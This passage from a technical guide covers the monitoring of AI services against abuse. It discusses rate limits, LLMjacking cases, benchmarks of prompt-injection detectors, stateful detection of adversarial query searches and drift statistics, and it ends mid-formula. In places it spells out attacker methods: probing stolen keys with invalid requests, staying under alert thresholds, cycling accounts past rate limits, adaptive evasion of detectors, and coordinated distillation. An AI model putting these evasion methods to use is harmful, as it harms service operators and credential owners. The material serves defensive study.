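In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days at one query a minute. If the attacker splits the work over 100 accounts, it takes 100 minutes. OWASP therefore recommends an additional limit on total use, and measures that make it harder to open many accounts, such as identity checks.

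A strict limit of one request a minute would also obstruct the employee whose application sends ten requests per claim. A method called a token bucket allows such bursts. Each account holds up to, say, 60 permits, uses one for each request and receives a new one every minute. The employee can send 60 requests at once if she has not used the system for an hour. The attacker can do the same, but this shortens his seven-day attack by only one hour.

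The delay is useful only if someone notices the attack in the meantime. OWASP says that a breach of the limit must trigger logging and possibly an incident investigation. If ordinary users almost never reach the limit, a breach is good evidence that something has changed. An attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it, but very steady use is unusual. The employee's hourly count varies by about 20, while the count for a script that sends 58 or 59 requests every hour through the night hardly varies.

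Total traffic can reveal an attack that isn't visible in any single account. The insurer's 100,000 requests in an eight-hour day average about 208 a minute. An attacker who uses 100 accounts at one request a minute each would increase total traffic by almost half. If he spreads the 10,000 queries over five working days, each account sends only 20 a day and total traffic rises by 2 percent. The operator would then have to link the accounts to find him, for example through shared payment or network data.

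Rate limits do little against attacks that need few queries. OWASP estimates that an adversarial patch takes tens of queries, and that prompt injection and attempts to extract training data take dozens to hundreds. Attackers can often use ready-made inputs instead. At one query a minute, several hundred queries take only a few hours.

A rate limit can also do harm if it blocks an emergency dispatch system or a real-time fraud check, and OWASP allows exceptions for these. The operator of such a system can still count requests and raise an alarm without refusing any.

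### How thefts of model access came to light

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to run language models at the owner's expense. Brucato (2024) described an early case in *LLMjacking*, written for the cloud security company Sysdig. The thieves took cloud credentials from a system with a known software flaw and had a script that could test them on ten AI services.

To test a credential without paying for an answer, the attackers asked Amazon's Bedrock service for a reply with a maximum length of minus one token. An error about the invalid length meant the credential had access to the model, whereas "access denied" would have meant it did not. Amazon's access log recorded these errors, and Brucato published a detection rule based on them. A developer's mistake can cause the same error, so investigators still need to consider the source address and the account's history.

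The thieves also checked whether the owner stored prompts, which Amazon's standard access log leaves out. One proxy program that can pool stolen credentials does not use Amazon keys with prompt logging switched on, according to its documentation. Prompt logging may deter some thieves as well as preserve evidence. An unexpected query about the logging settings is a warning sign.

Later bursts were easy to distinguish from normal use. iTWire reports that Sysdig recorded 61,000 model requests in three hours on 11 July 2024. MSSP Alert reports a burst that month of 80,000 requests in three hours, with a bill of $24,000 to $30,000. It also says that one person can make 500 to 1,000 calls or more a day. At 1,000 calls a day, one person would take two months to make 61,000 requests.

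Microsoft discovered the theft of customers' API keys by a group it calls Storm-2139 through the prohibited content the group generated, not through unusual request volume. According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate such content, then investigated and found that the keys were stolen. Each key was a string of 52 random characters, and anyone who sent a valid one could pass as the customer. The group's software formatted its requests to resemble legitimate ones and sent them through a proxy server.

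Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* explains that the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources and resold access. Microsoft sued in December 2024, seized a website the group relied on, and later named four defendants.

The complaint also mentions three users who gained unlawful access but did not appear to generate prohibited content, so a content filter would have had little to flag in their requests.

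Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a more organised trade, based partly on incidents that its security company Mandiant investigated this year. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) gives details from the report. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, over twice the $46,000 worst case that Brucato calculated in 2024. In one theft, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. A daily cost report might not have reached the victim until after the theft had ended.

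These thieves also tried to avoid alarms. One group tested keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits. A new account has no history from which to build a baseline, so the operator should also monitor account creation and each project's total use.

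In several incidents, attackers switched on AI services that the victim had turned off. Mandiant advises watching for changes to AI accounts and services. An alarm on such a change can come before the first expensive request.

A case from May 2026 shows how little time remains once the requests begin. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes how the security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's steps:

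1. The attacker used a long-term access key to enter a cloud account and test its permissions.
2. The cloud service refused access to the AI models.
3. The attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the requirements for model access.
4. The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,700 a second, before the service began to throttle them.

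A security team could hardly have reacted within those two minutes, but an automatic limit could have. The team could have noticed the theft earlier from the refused request or the new permissions.

Decoys can detect thieves without a baseline of normal use. Techzine reports that researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. An operator can similarly leave a fake API key in a code repository. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so even one attempt is suspicious. However, the decoy can't detect a thief who never finds it.

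The published cases probably overrepresent large thefts. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig says thieves who do not automate very heavy use may go unnoticed. For example, a thief who sends 20 ordinary questions a day through a busy company's key would barely change the company's bill.

### Shared addresses and authorised users

Many people can share one network address. If 500 employees behind an office's public address each send 40 requests an hour, the provider sees 20,000 requests an hour from that address. A thief inside the office who sends another 1,000 raises the total by only 5 percent, and blocking the address would lock out everyone. OWASP suggests using addresses or device characteristics to tell users apart only when no reliable identity is available. The operator should therefore give each employee a separate identity and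 send it with each request.

A separate identity still does not show what its owner intends. An employee who copies customers' details at her own desk, during her usual hours and at her usual rate, matches her baseline. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* adds that baselines may not capture the full range of legitimate use, so an honest employee doing unusual work can look more suspicious than a thief who keeps to a normal routine.

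### Agents acting for an employee

Agents make these baselines harder to use because they call models at machine speed under someone else's authority. Suppose the employee asks an agent to process 200 letters at 12 calls each, and it makes all 2,400 calls within minutes. Her baseline is 40 requests an hour with a standard deviation of 20, so this is 118 standard deviations above it, even though she has done nothing wrong.

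CrowdStrike found that AI agents trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does, which makes attacks harder to distinguish from expected behaviour.

An operator can give an agent its own identity and measure its calls per task. If an agent that processes letters normally makes 12 calls per letter, 60 calls on one letter deserve attention, however many letters it processes that day. The operator should rebuild this baseline after changing the model or tools, because a new version may need more or fewer calls for the same work.

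OWASP recommends short-lived credentials for agents, restricted to particular services and operations and tied to the environment where the agent runs. Every later call should also identify the agent that delegated the work and the person who originally requested it. If the insurer's agent delegates a policy lookup to a second agent, the policy system's record would then list both agents and employee 2207, instead of only the second agent. OWASP also advises starting a new session for each task and limiting the total number of actions per session.

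Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, but they do not prevent theft. Help Net Security describes a fake sign-up portal that tricked visitors into pasting data containing an active access token, which let the attackers bypass passwords and additional login checks. Some older services accept only permanent keys, so operators cannot use short-lived credentials everywhere.

Even a complete chain of identities and a baseline for each task would not reveal an agent that obeys the hidden instruction in the customer's letter, because the agent can propose the payment within its usual 12 calls.

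## Testing single inputs and sequences from one account

The insurer has to test the text itself to notice the hidden instruction in the customer's letter. An operator can measure how unusual an input is, compare it with known attacks, or look for earlier inputs from the same account that closely resemble it.

### Measuring how unusual an input is

The straight-line distance from the centre of the baseline does not account for some features normally rising and falling together. Suppose the insurer also uses a model that checks car claims for fraud, and its inputs include the repair cost and the number of damaged parts. The insurer standardises both features, so that 0 is the average and 2 is two standard deviations above it. Their correlation is 0.8, because more damage usually costs more to repair.

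A claim at (2, 2) has a high cost and many damaged parts, while a claim at (2, −2) has the same high cost but unusually few damaged parts. Only the second combination is strange, but both claims lie 2.83 from the centre, and each feature deviates by two standard deviations in both.

The Mahalanobis distance D captures this difference. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the input, μ is the baseline average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

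D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

The claim with many damaged parts scores (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, and the claim with few damaged parts scores (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40. If the features follow a normal distribution, 99 percent of harmless claims score below 9.2, so only the second claim raises an alarm. About 11 percent of harmless claims would score 4.4 or more, but only about two in a billion would reach 40. Real data usually contain more extreme cases than a normal distribution predicts, so the insurer should set the threshold from the scores of fresh harmless claims.

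The method is harder to use on embeddings. An embedding of 1,000 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 500,000 different entries, and a baseline of 1,000 letters is too small to estimate a matrix that can be inverted. The insurer would need more letters or shorter embeddings. Using many features can also hide a suspicious value in one of them. With 50 uncorrelated features, a harmless input has an average squared distance of 50, and the 99 percent threshold is 76. An input that deviates by four standard deviations in one feature and is ordinary in the other 49 has an average squared distance of 65, so it usually passes.

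Distance from a centre also works badly when normal inputs form several groups. If half the insurer's letters are about cars and half about burst pipes, the centre lies between the two groups, where there may be no letters. A strange text that falls in this gap would get a very low anomaly score. The insurer can instead use the new letter's average distance to the nearest stored letters, perhaps the closest five, as the score. This requires keeping the individual embeddings and searching them for every request.

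Another anomaly score is the size of the error an autoencoder makes when it compresses an input and then rebuilds it. An operator trains this neural network on normal inputs, so it usually rebuilds similar ones well and makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones.

The score that takes the least computation uses the main model's confidence. Suppose a model sorts letters into car, home and travel claims. It returns probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 for one letter and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for another. Subtracting the highest probability from 1 gives anomaly scores of 0.04 and 0.60. However, a harmless letter about a car that hit a house would also get a high score. Neural networks also sometimes return high probabilities for inputs unlike anything in their training data, which gives those inputs low anomaly scores.

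None of these tests needs examples of attacks, so they can in principle detect new kinds of attack, but they also flag harmless new inputs like the hailstorm letters. A rise in such alarms across many users calls for testing the whole traffic window.

### Classifiers trained on known attacks

Operators can also train a classifier on labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs. Prompt-injection detectors are usually small language models that score how likely a text is to be an attack. Such a detector can flag a letter containing hostile instructions even if the rest of the letter is typical, and ignore an unusual letter that contains no instructions. It is less reliable on attacks and harmless texts that differ from its training examples.

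In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen of these detectors on texts that AI agents receive from their tools. Two of the tests used simulated environments. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. For these, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without running a language model, so the results were harmless by construction. He then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled every result that had changed as injected. A third test, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

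The table shows seven of the detectors. For the last three columns, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1 percent of the harmless inputs in that test.

| Detector | False alarms on AgentDojo at the default threshold | Attacks detected, AgentDojo | Attacks detected, τ-bench | Attacks detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
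| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

An operator who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which detects almost no attacks on AgentDojo at the same false-alarm rate. At its default threshold, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. If every flagged tool result had stopped the agent, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8 percent of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

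Liu traced these differences to training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Those prompts did not help PIGuard, which detected 52.1 percent of the tool results with attacks from its training data and 55.8 percent of those with new attacks. Horizon-Labs' training data apparently contained none of the test attacks, but it did include documents and tool results with planted instructions. The format around an attack therefore seems to matter more than the attack's wording. An insurer should test detectors on its own letters, with instructions planted in some of them.

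Detection rates also depended on the attacker's aim. PIGuard detected 93 percent of the BIPIA instructions to do some unrelated, harmless task, but no other method detected more than 39 percent. The insurer's hostile letter is closest to BIPIA's attacks that change the answer to the user's own question. Sheltron detected 87 percent of these, while Qwen, a general-purpose language model that Liu prompted to judge the texts, detected 1 percent. Liu asked Qwen about unwanted actions, so a different question might have produced a better result.

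*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study by eBay researchers, reports much lower detection rates. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 detected 1.2 percent of attacks, compared with 69.4 percent on AgentDojo. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, detected 8.4 percent, and Jev, a commercial model designed to return reliable probabilities, detected 12.5 percent.

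The choice of test data probably explains much of the gap. About 86 percent of the attacks came from BIPIA, where Prompt Guard 2 also did poorly in Liu's study. Nearly all the harmless examples came from a benchmark that includes prompts written to look like attacks. Lowering the threshold slightly would not have helped much, because Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed at the default threshold an average attack probability of about 1 percent. A combined system that passed uncertain cases to the GPT-5.5 judge had to pass on more than 91 percent of all inputs to miss fewer than 1 percent of attacks, and it still blocked at least 40 percent of the harmless inputs.

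*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests detectors on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One detector reached an F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, above 0.98 on ordinary test data, but flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. None of the detectors the researchers trained could achieve both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent or less on those prompts at any single threshold. Training with more harmless lookalikes almost eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had constructed, but reduced them far less on prompts from public collections. A customer who writes "Please ignore my previous instructions and use my new bank account" could cause the same kind of false alarm.

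Results for ProtectAI's detectors vary just as widely. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that the second version of ProtectAI's detector caught 8 percent of injections hidden in outside material, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2 percent. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI classifier caught 88.8 percent of attacks in texts that a system retrieves to answer questions, with a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. In the same test, Meta's original Prompt Guard caught 90 percent of attacks but flagged 69 percent of the harmless texts, including ordinary how-to instructions.

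A language model used as a judge is no more predictable. Fomin tried four prompts for the same task, and the judge's detection rate ranged from 11 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4 percent, to 93 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 18.9 percent. He also built a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent, it detected 68.2 percent of the hidden injections, compared with 46 percent for the judge.

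Agents that browse the web also encounter attacks in images. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that text detectors usually recognise explicit instructions, but that results vary greatly between attacks. When prompted to find injections in screenshots, GPT-4o detected over 90 percent of two kinds of attack and none of another.

All the attacks in Liu's study were fixed in advance, so he treats his detection rates as upper bounds. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can look for wording it misses.

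### Why evasion inputs pass anomaly tests

Attackers design evasion inputs to resemble normal ones. For example, a fraudster who inflates a repair cost can also list more damaged parts. This moves the claim from (2, −2) to (2, 2) and lowers its squared Mahalanobis distance from 40 to 4.4.

An attacker's changes to an image can be too small for people to notice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight of size w, positive or negative, and adds the results. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.03 in the most harmful direction changes the total by 0.03 × 3,072 × w = 92w. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically changes the total by 0.03 × √3,072 × w = 1.7w. The attacker's image can therefore look like one with slight camera noise and still get a very different answer. Neural networks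 are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in a similar way.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten detectors, including those of Hendrycks and Gimpel and of Metzen and colleagues, with attacks that took the detector into account. The detectors relied on statistical properties that early researchers hoped would reveal adversarial inputs, but these properties came from particular attack methods, and attackers could avoid them.

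Florian Tramèr's 2022 paper gave a theoretical reason for doubt. Suppose a detector flags every misleading input within a distance ε of a normal one, and never flags the normal input itself. Anyone could then build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Take the possibly manipulated input and search all points within ε/2 of it.
2. Find any point that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original normal input is within that range.
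3. Return the model's answer for the accepted point. This point is at most ε from the original, so if its answer were wrong, the detector would have flagged it.

The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it shows that reliable detection is nearly as hard as reliable classification. Tramèr applied the argument to 13 published detectors. The results claimed for 11 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which suggests that the detectors' tests had been too weak.

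The same problem has since appeared with language models. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that prompt injection defences that do well against fixed attacks can fail when attackers adapt to them.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers set an unrealistic standard by expecting the model alone to withstand every attack. Real attackers often use simpler methods. The paper cites a study of a deployed phishing detector, where attackers blurred and cropped images or misspelled words and used none of the published attack algorithms. Many attackers also have to send a series of trial inputs, which an operator can watch for even if the final input looks normal.

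### Stateful detection step by step

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed watching for this search. Nearest-neighbour distance is useful here too, but the suspicious inputs are the ones that lie too close to earlier ones. Their system for an image classifier works as follows:

1. It stores each account's recent images for a limited time or up to a fixed number.
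2. A neural network turns each image into an embedding of 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network to give slightly altered copies of an image similar embeddings.
3. For each new image, the system finds the 50 nearest earlier images from the same account and averages their distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm. The researchers chose a threshold that would flag 0.1 percent of the ordinary training images if someone submitted them in random order.
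5. The operator blocks the account, and the system clears its history.

In an invented example, the system uses three neighbours and a threshold of 1. If a new image's nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 and the system raises an alarm. An unrelated photo with neighbours at 4, 5 and 6 has an average of 5 and passes. The system needs three stored images before it can test a fourth, and it starts again after each alarm. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* that ten images can therefore cause at most two alarms.

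With 50 neighbours, the detector can raise at most one alarm for every 51 images. In the experiments, one standard attack needed 14,720 images on average and caused 288 alarms, the maximum possible. Another needed 325,200 images and caused 6,377 alarms, also about the maximum. Both attacks eventually succeeded, but an attacker who lost an account at every alarm would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one misleading image.

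Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false-alarm rate, which makes the attack harder to hide, but it also delays the first alarm. Chen and colleagues chose 50 because going higher added little benefit.

Zheng and colleagues found that stateful detection was also highly effective against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes someone else's model do a different job, such as sorting medical images with an animal classifier. It was less effective when the attacker did most of the preparation on another model.

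The false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent depends on ordinary users sending unrelated images, but many send similar ones. A security camera sends thousands of almost identical pictures, and a photographer may upload ten shots of the same scene. An insurer that applied the method to text would have a similar problem because its application adds the same fixed instructions to every request. The insurer should compare only the letters and the employees' own words, and allow for standard forms that many customers submit.

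### Separate histories and a shared history

If a monitor keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker can avoid building up a suspicious history by sending one trial input from each of 100 accounts. A shared history prevents this, because the monitor compares each input with those from all users.

Blacklight, a detector that Huiying Li and colleagues published in 2022, uses a shared history of hashes. It rounds an image's pixel values and hashes short, overlapping stretches of them. Rounding gives near-copies many identical hashes, so Blacklight can raise an alarm when enough of an image's hashes match those of an earlier one. Looking up hashes is much faster than calculating distances.

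Eykholt and colleagues tested whether a shared history leads to false alarms when users send similar material. They ran Blacklight on 117,577 photographs of landmarks, 10,000 small images of objects and animals, and 4,890 recordings of spoken commands, and found no false matches. However, pictures from a fixed camera share most of their background, whereas different people's photographs of the same landmark vary in angle and light. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) found that Blacklight's default settings flagged harmless fixed-camera pictures. Stricter settings avoided these false alarms but missed many more attack inputs.

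Lee and colleagues added a second test that uses the model's confidence over time. When someone searches for an image that misleads the model, its confidence in the original answer tends to drift because each attempt builds on the last. For a series of similar camera pictures, the researchers expect the confidence to vary without a trend. Once their system has collected at least 15 similar inputs, it applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. The system flagged none of 300 harmless series, which included camera pictures and noisy copies of one image, and detected most or all of the attacks. Pictures from a camera filming a slow sunset might be harder to distinguish from an attack, because the model's confidence could drift there too.

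With the second test, the system needed an average of up to 20 inputs to identify an attack on small images and up to 45 on larger ones, so the fastest attacks may succeed before the system identifies them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *AdvQDet* that one attack on an undefended classifier of small images succeeded after 17 inputs on average.

AdvQDet aims to detect an attack within its first few inputs. Wang and colleagues started with the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They tuned it to give nearly the same embedding to altered versions of an image, including versions crafted to mislead it. The system compares each new image with a shared history and raises an alarm if a single earlier image is similar enough, rather than requiring 50 neighbours. Across seven kinds of attack and five sets of images, it detected 97 percent of attacks within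 three inputs and 99 percent within five. Blacklight detected 49 and 50 percent within the same limits. These are detection rates for attacks, so an operator would still have to measure how often AdvQDet flags harmless near-copies.

A history shared across accounts takes more storage and longer to search than a single account's history. Wang and colleagues calculate that 100 inputs from each of a million users would take up about 191 gigabytes. They measured 8.3 milliseconds to compare one input with a million stored embeddings on a graphics card. At that speed, searching all 100 million would take about 0.8 seconds per request, so a large service would need lower precision, more hardware or an approximate search. For a single account that sent 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours, Chen and colleagues estimated 5.5 gigabytes, and most accounts would need far less.

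Pooling different users' inputs in one history creates other problems. If two customers upload the same popular picture, the second upload may raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues suggest answering a flagged input with the stored answer to the earlier one, which gives an attacker no new information and usually does little harm to an honest user. This is reasonable when the answer is an image label, but risky when it is text from a language model, which might contain another customer's private details. A provider's contracts may also forbid it to compare inputs across companies. The insurer could still keep one history for all its employees, alongside a separate history for each account.

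### Malware and model extraction

Similarity between inputs is a weaker sign of attack when an attacker can change an input a lot without making it useless to them. A malware detector, for example, may describe a program by thousands of features that are either present or absent, such as the system functions it calls. An attacker can add many harmless features at once, so successive versions of the program may look quite different.

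Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, therefore combined several signs in a system that keeps a shared history of the last 10,000 inputs. For each new program, it calculates six scores from:

- the distance to the most similar earlier program;
- the number of features that the new program shares with an earlier one;
- the total number of features, compared once with the training data and once with the history;
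- the error of an autoencoder, compared in the same two ways.

Suppose two programs in the training data differ in 50 features on average, and a new program differs from an earlier one in only five. The distance score is then (50 − 5) / 50 = 0.9, which is high. Attackers can add harmless features to increase this distance, but they have to keep the parts that make the program harmful, so the count of shared features can still reveal the attack. A small model trained on simulated normal use and attacks combines the six scores into one decision.

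Rashid and Such tested MalProtect with several malware classifiers on three sets of programs. Attackers who knew the training data evaded the classifiers at average rates that peaked between 84 and 94 percent. MalProtect reduced the rates to between 5 and 13 percent, compared with average rates of 19 to 71 percent for older stateful detectors. It usually raised an alarm within about six inputs. The autoencoder error influenced MalProtect's decisions most, while the similarity scores, on which some older detectors depend entirely, mattered less. With a full history, the analysis took up to 0.6 seconds per program, which may be acceptable for a file scan but slow for a busy payment check.

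In model extraction, the attacker wants to cover the model's whole range of answers, so many near-copies are not always the best sign of an attack. PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, assumes that the distances between an account's inputs roughly follow a normal distribution in ordinary use. Artificial inputs can disturb this pattern. For example, a script that alternates between real photographs and slightly altered copies produces one cluster of large distances and another of small ones. PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk test to measure how well the distances fit a normal distribution, and raises an alarm when the fit is poor.

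The assumption does not always hold. On malware data, Rashid and Such found that PRADA had a very high false-alarm rate on nearly all their datasets and seemed to flag most inputs whatever their source. An insurer's letters might also cause false alarms, since standard forms and free-form complaints could produce separate clusters of distances without any attack. Conversely, someone who extracts a language model with natural questions might not trigger an alarm. PRADA also examines one account at a time, so it can miss coordinated accounts that each send a small part of the inputs.

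### How much adaptive attackers reduce detection

Attackers who know that an operator compares inputs can try to disguise theirs so that they look less alike. Chen and colleagues tested several disguises against their own system. The most effective one succeeded in 76 percent of attempts and caused 97 alarms on average, compared with 288 for the less conspicuous of the two undisguised attacks. An attacker would still need about 97 accounts. If the system kept inputs for 100 hours, an attacker with a single account who waited for the stored inputs to expire before each alarm would need more than a year.

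Later attacks were more successful. In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues published an attack method that adjusts to a stateful detector's responses. When Wang and colleagues repeated it, the attacks succeeded 53 to 100 percent of the time against Chen and colleagues' system on small images, and 37 to 100 percent of the time against Blacklight. None succeeded against AdvQDet, even when the attacks used full knowledge of its encoder. MalProtect also withstood an attacker who knew all its components. But AdvQDet's and MalProtect's designers ran these tests themselves, and Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results are a reason to wait for others to try.

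Even a detector that attackers can evade may delay them. Eykholt and colleagues gave Blacklight a history of only 50 inputs and ran 100 attacks of a common kind against a hardened image classifier. All 100 succeeded without monitoring, while 13 succeeded before Blacklight raised an alarm. Attackers could evade detection with such a short history by mixing in enough harmless inputs, but this took time and money, and they had to guess how long the history was.

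Stateful detection cannot reveal an attack that the attacker prepared elsewhere. Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers at Silent Break Security evaded the email filter of the security company Proofpoint. The filter's scores were visible in the headers of scanned emails. The researchers sent many emails, collected the scores and used them to train their own copy of the filter. They could then search for a message that would get through by testing candidates on the copy, and Proofpoint had no record of these tests.

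## Telling an attack on the input stream from ordinary change

An attacker who sends ordinary questions from many accounts can pass both tests of single inputs and comparisons with each account's history. The operator can still compare a traffic window, which is all requests in a fixed period or batch, with the baseline. But hailstorms, new products and software faults can also change the traffic in a window, so an operator who detects a change still has to find its cause.

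### Normal inputs in an abnormal batch

Suppose 10 percent of the letters in the insurer's baseline lie more than 0.20 from the centre, and a single letter still raises an alarm only if it lies more than 0.25 away. A window of 200 letters should then contain about 20 beyond 0.20. If it contains 60, all between 0.20 and 0.25, no letter raises an alarm. But if the letters are independent, the standard deviation of the count is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 4.2, so a count of 60 is 9.4 standard deviations above the expected 20.

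Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example based on campaigns to copy the company's Claude models. A prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning seems harmless by itself. The attack becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and made the copying prompts harder to detect by mixing them with unrelated customers' requests.

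Many harmless events also change a window:

| Cause | Possible change in the insurer's inputs | How the insurer can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | A car rental company sends hundreds of short, standardised letters | Account creation dates and new contracts |
| Season | Hail damage in summer, burst pipes in winter | The same weeks in earlier years |
| Product change | A new travel policy brings questions about cancelled flights | The launch date |
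| Broken data feed | A scanner drops the second page of every letter | Text lengths and counts of empty fields |
| Software update | The claims application adds a sentence to every request | The version fields in the request records |

The NSA also lists mergers as a harmless cause of change, because staff of the combined company may use data in new ways that a security model wrongly flags as a threat. The NSA's rule of thumb is that abrupt change suggests an attack, but this rule can miss an attacker who increases traffic gradually over months.

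### The population stability index

The simplest drift tests sort inputs into categories and compare their shares. Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their customers still resemble those in the data behind a credit-scoring model. The formula is

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ),

where qⱼ is the baseline share of category j, Pⱼ is its share in the new window, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the insurer's letters normally consist of 50 percent car, 30 percent home and 20 percent travel claims, and this week's shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent.

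| Category | Baseline q | This week P | P − q | ln(P / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Home | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is 0.063. Growing and shrinking categories both increase it, because the two factors always have the same sign. By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The insurer would therefore take no action.

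Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that these levels don't account for the size of the window. An operator can instead simulate many windows of the same size from the baseline shares, calculate the index for each, and set the level at the value that only 5 percent of them exceed. For three categories and m letters, this value is roughly 6/m, or 0.12 for 50 letters and 0.0006 for 10,000. A window of 50 letters can therefore exceed the warning level by chance, while an index of 0.063 in a window of 10,000 almost certainly reflects a real change.

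A real change can be too small to matter. In one of du Pisanie and colleagues' examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50 to 50.5 percent. The change is statistically significant on a standard test, although few banks would care about it. The researchers suggest also reporting the overlap, found by taking the smaller of the two shares in each category and adding them up. For the insurer's letters, the overlap is 40 + 30 + 20 = 90 percent, which is easier to explain to a manager than an index of 0.063.

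The index becomes infinite if a category is empty in either the baseline or the new window. The first letter about a new pet policy would cause this, so the operator should merge very rare categories with larger ones. A more serious weakness is that the index doesn't reflect changes within a category. Someone who copies the model by sending it 5,000 car questions, 3,000 home questions and 2,000 travel questions produces an index of zero.

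### One account or a thousand

If the insurer received 10,000 letters this week, the travel category contains 1,000 more than usual. The index is 0.063 whether one customer account uploaded all the extra letters or 1,000 accounts uploaded one each, because it is calculated only from the categories' shares. The access log shows which happened.

The insurer can also measure how much a single account contributes to the index by recalculating it without that account. If one account sent the 1,000 letters, removing it leaves 4,000 car, 3,000 home and 2,000 travel claims, and the index falls to 0.012. If 1,000 accounts sent one letter each, removing any one of them has almost no effect.

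If a shift comes from one account, the insurer should check who is using it, since it might be a travel agency with a backlog or a thief with a stolen password. A shift spread over 1,000 accounts is more likely to have a common cause such as an airline strike, but coordinated accounts can produce the same pattern, so the insurer should also look for links among the accounts.

### Comparing batches with maximum mean discrepancy

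Sorting letters into three categories discards most of what they say. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two batches of embeddings directly. It takes the average similarity within each batch and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. A common version of its square is

MMD² = 1/(m(m−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

- x₁ to xₘ are the embeddings of m baseline inputs, and y₁ to yₙ are those of the n inputs in the new window.
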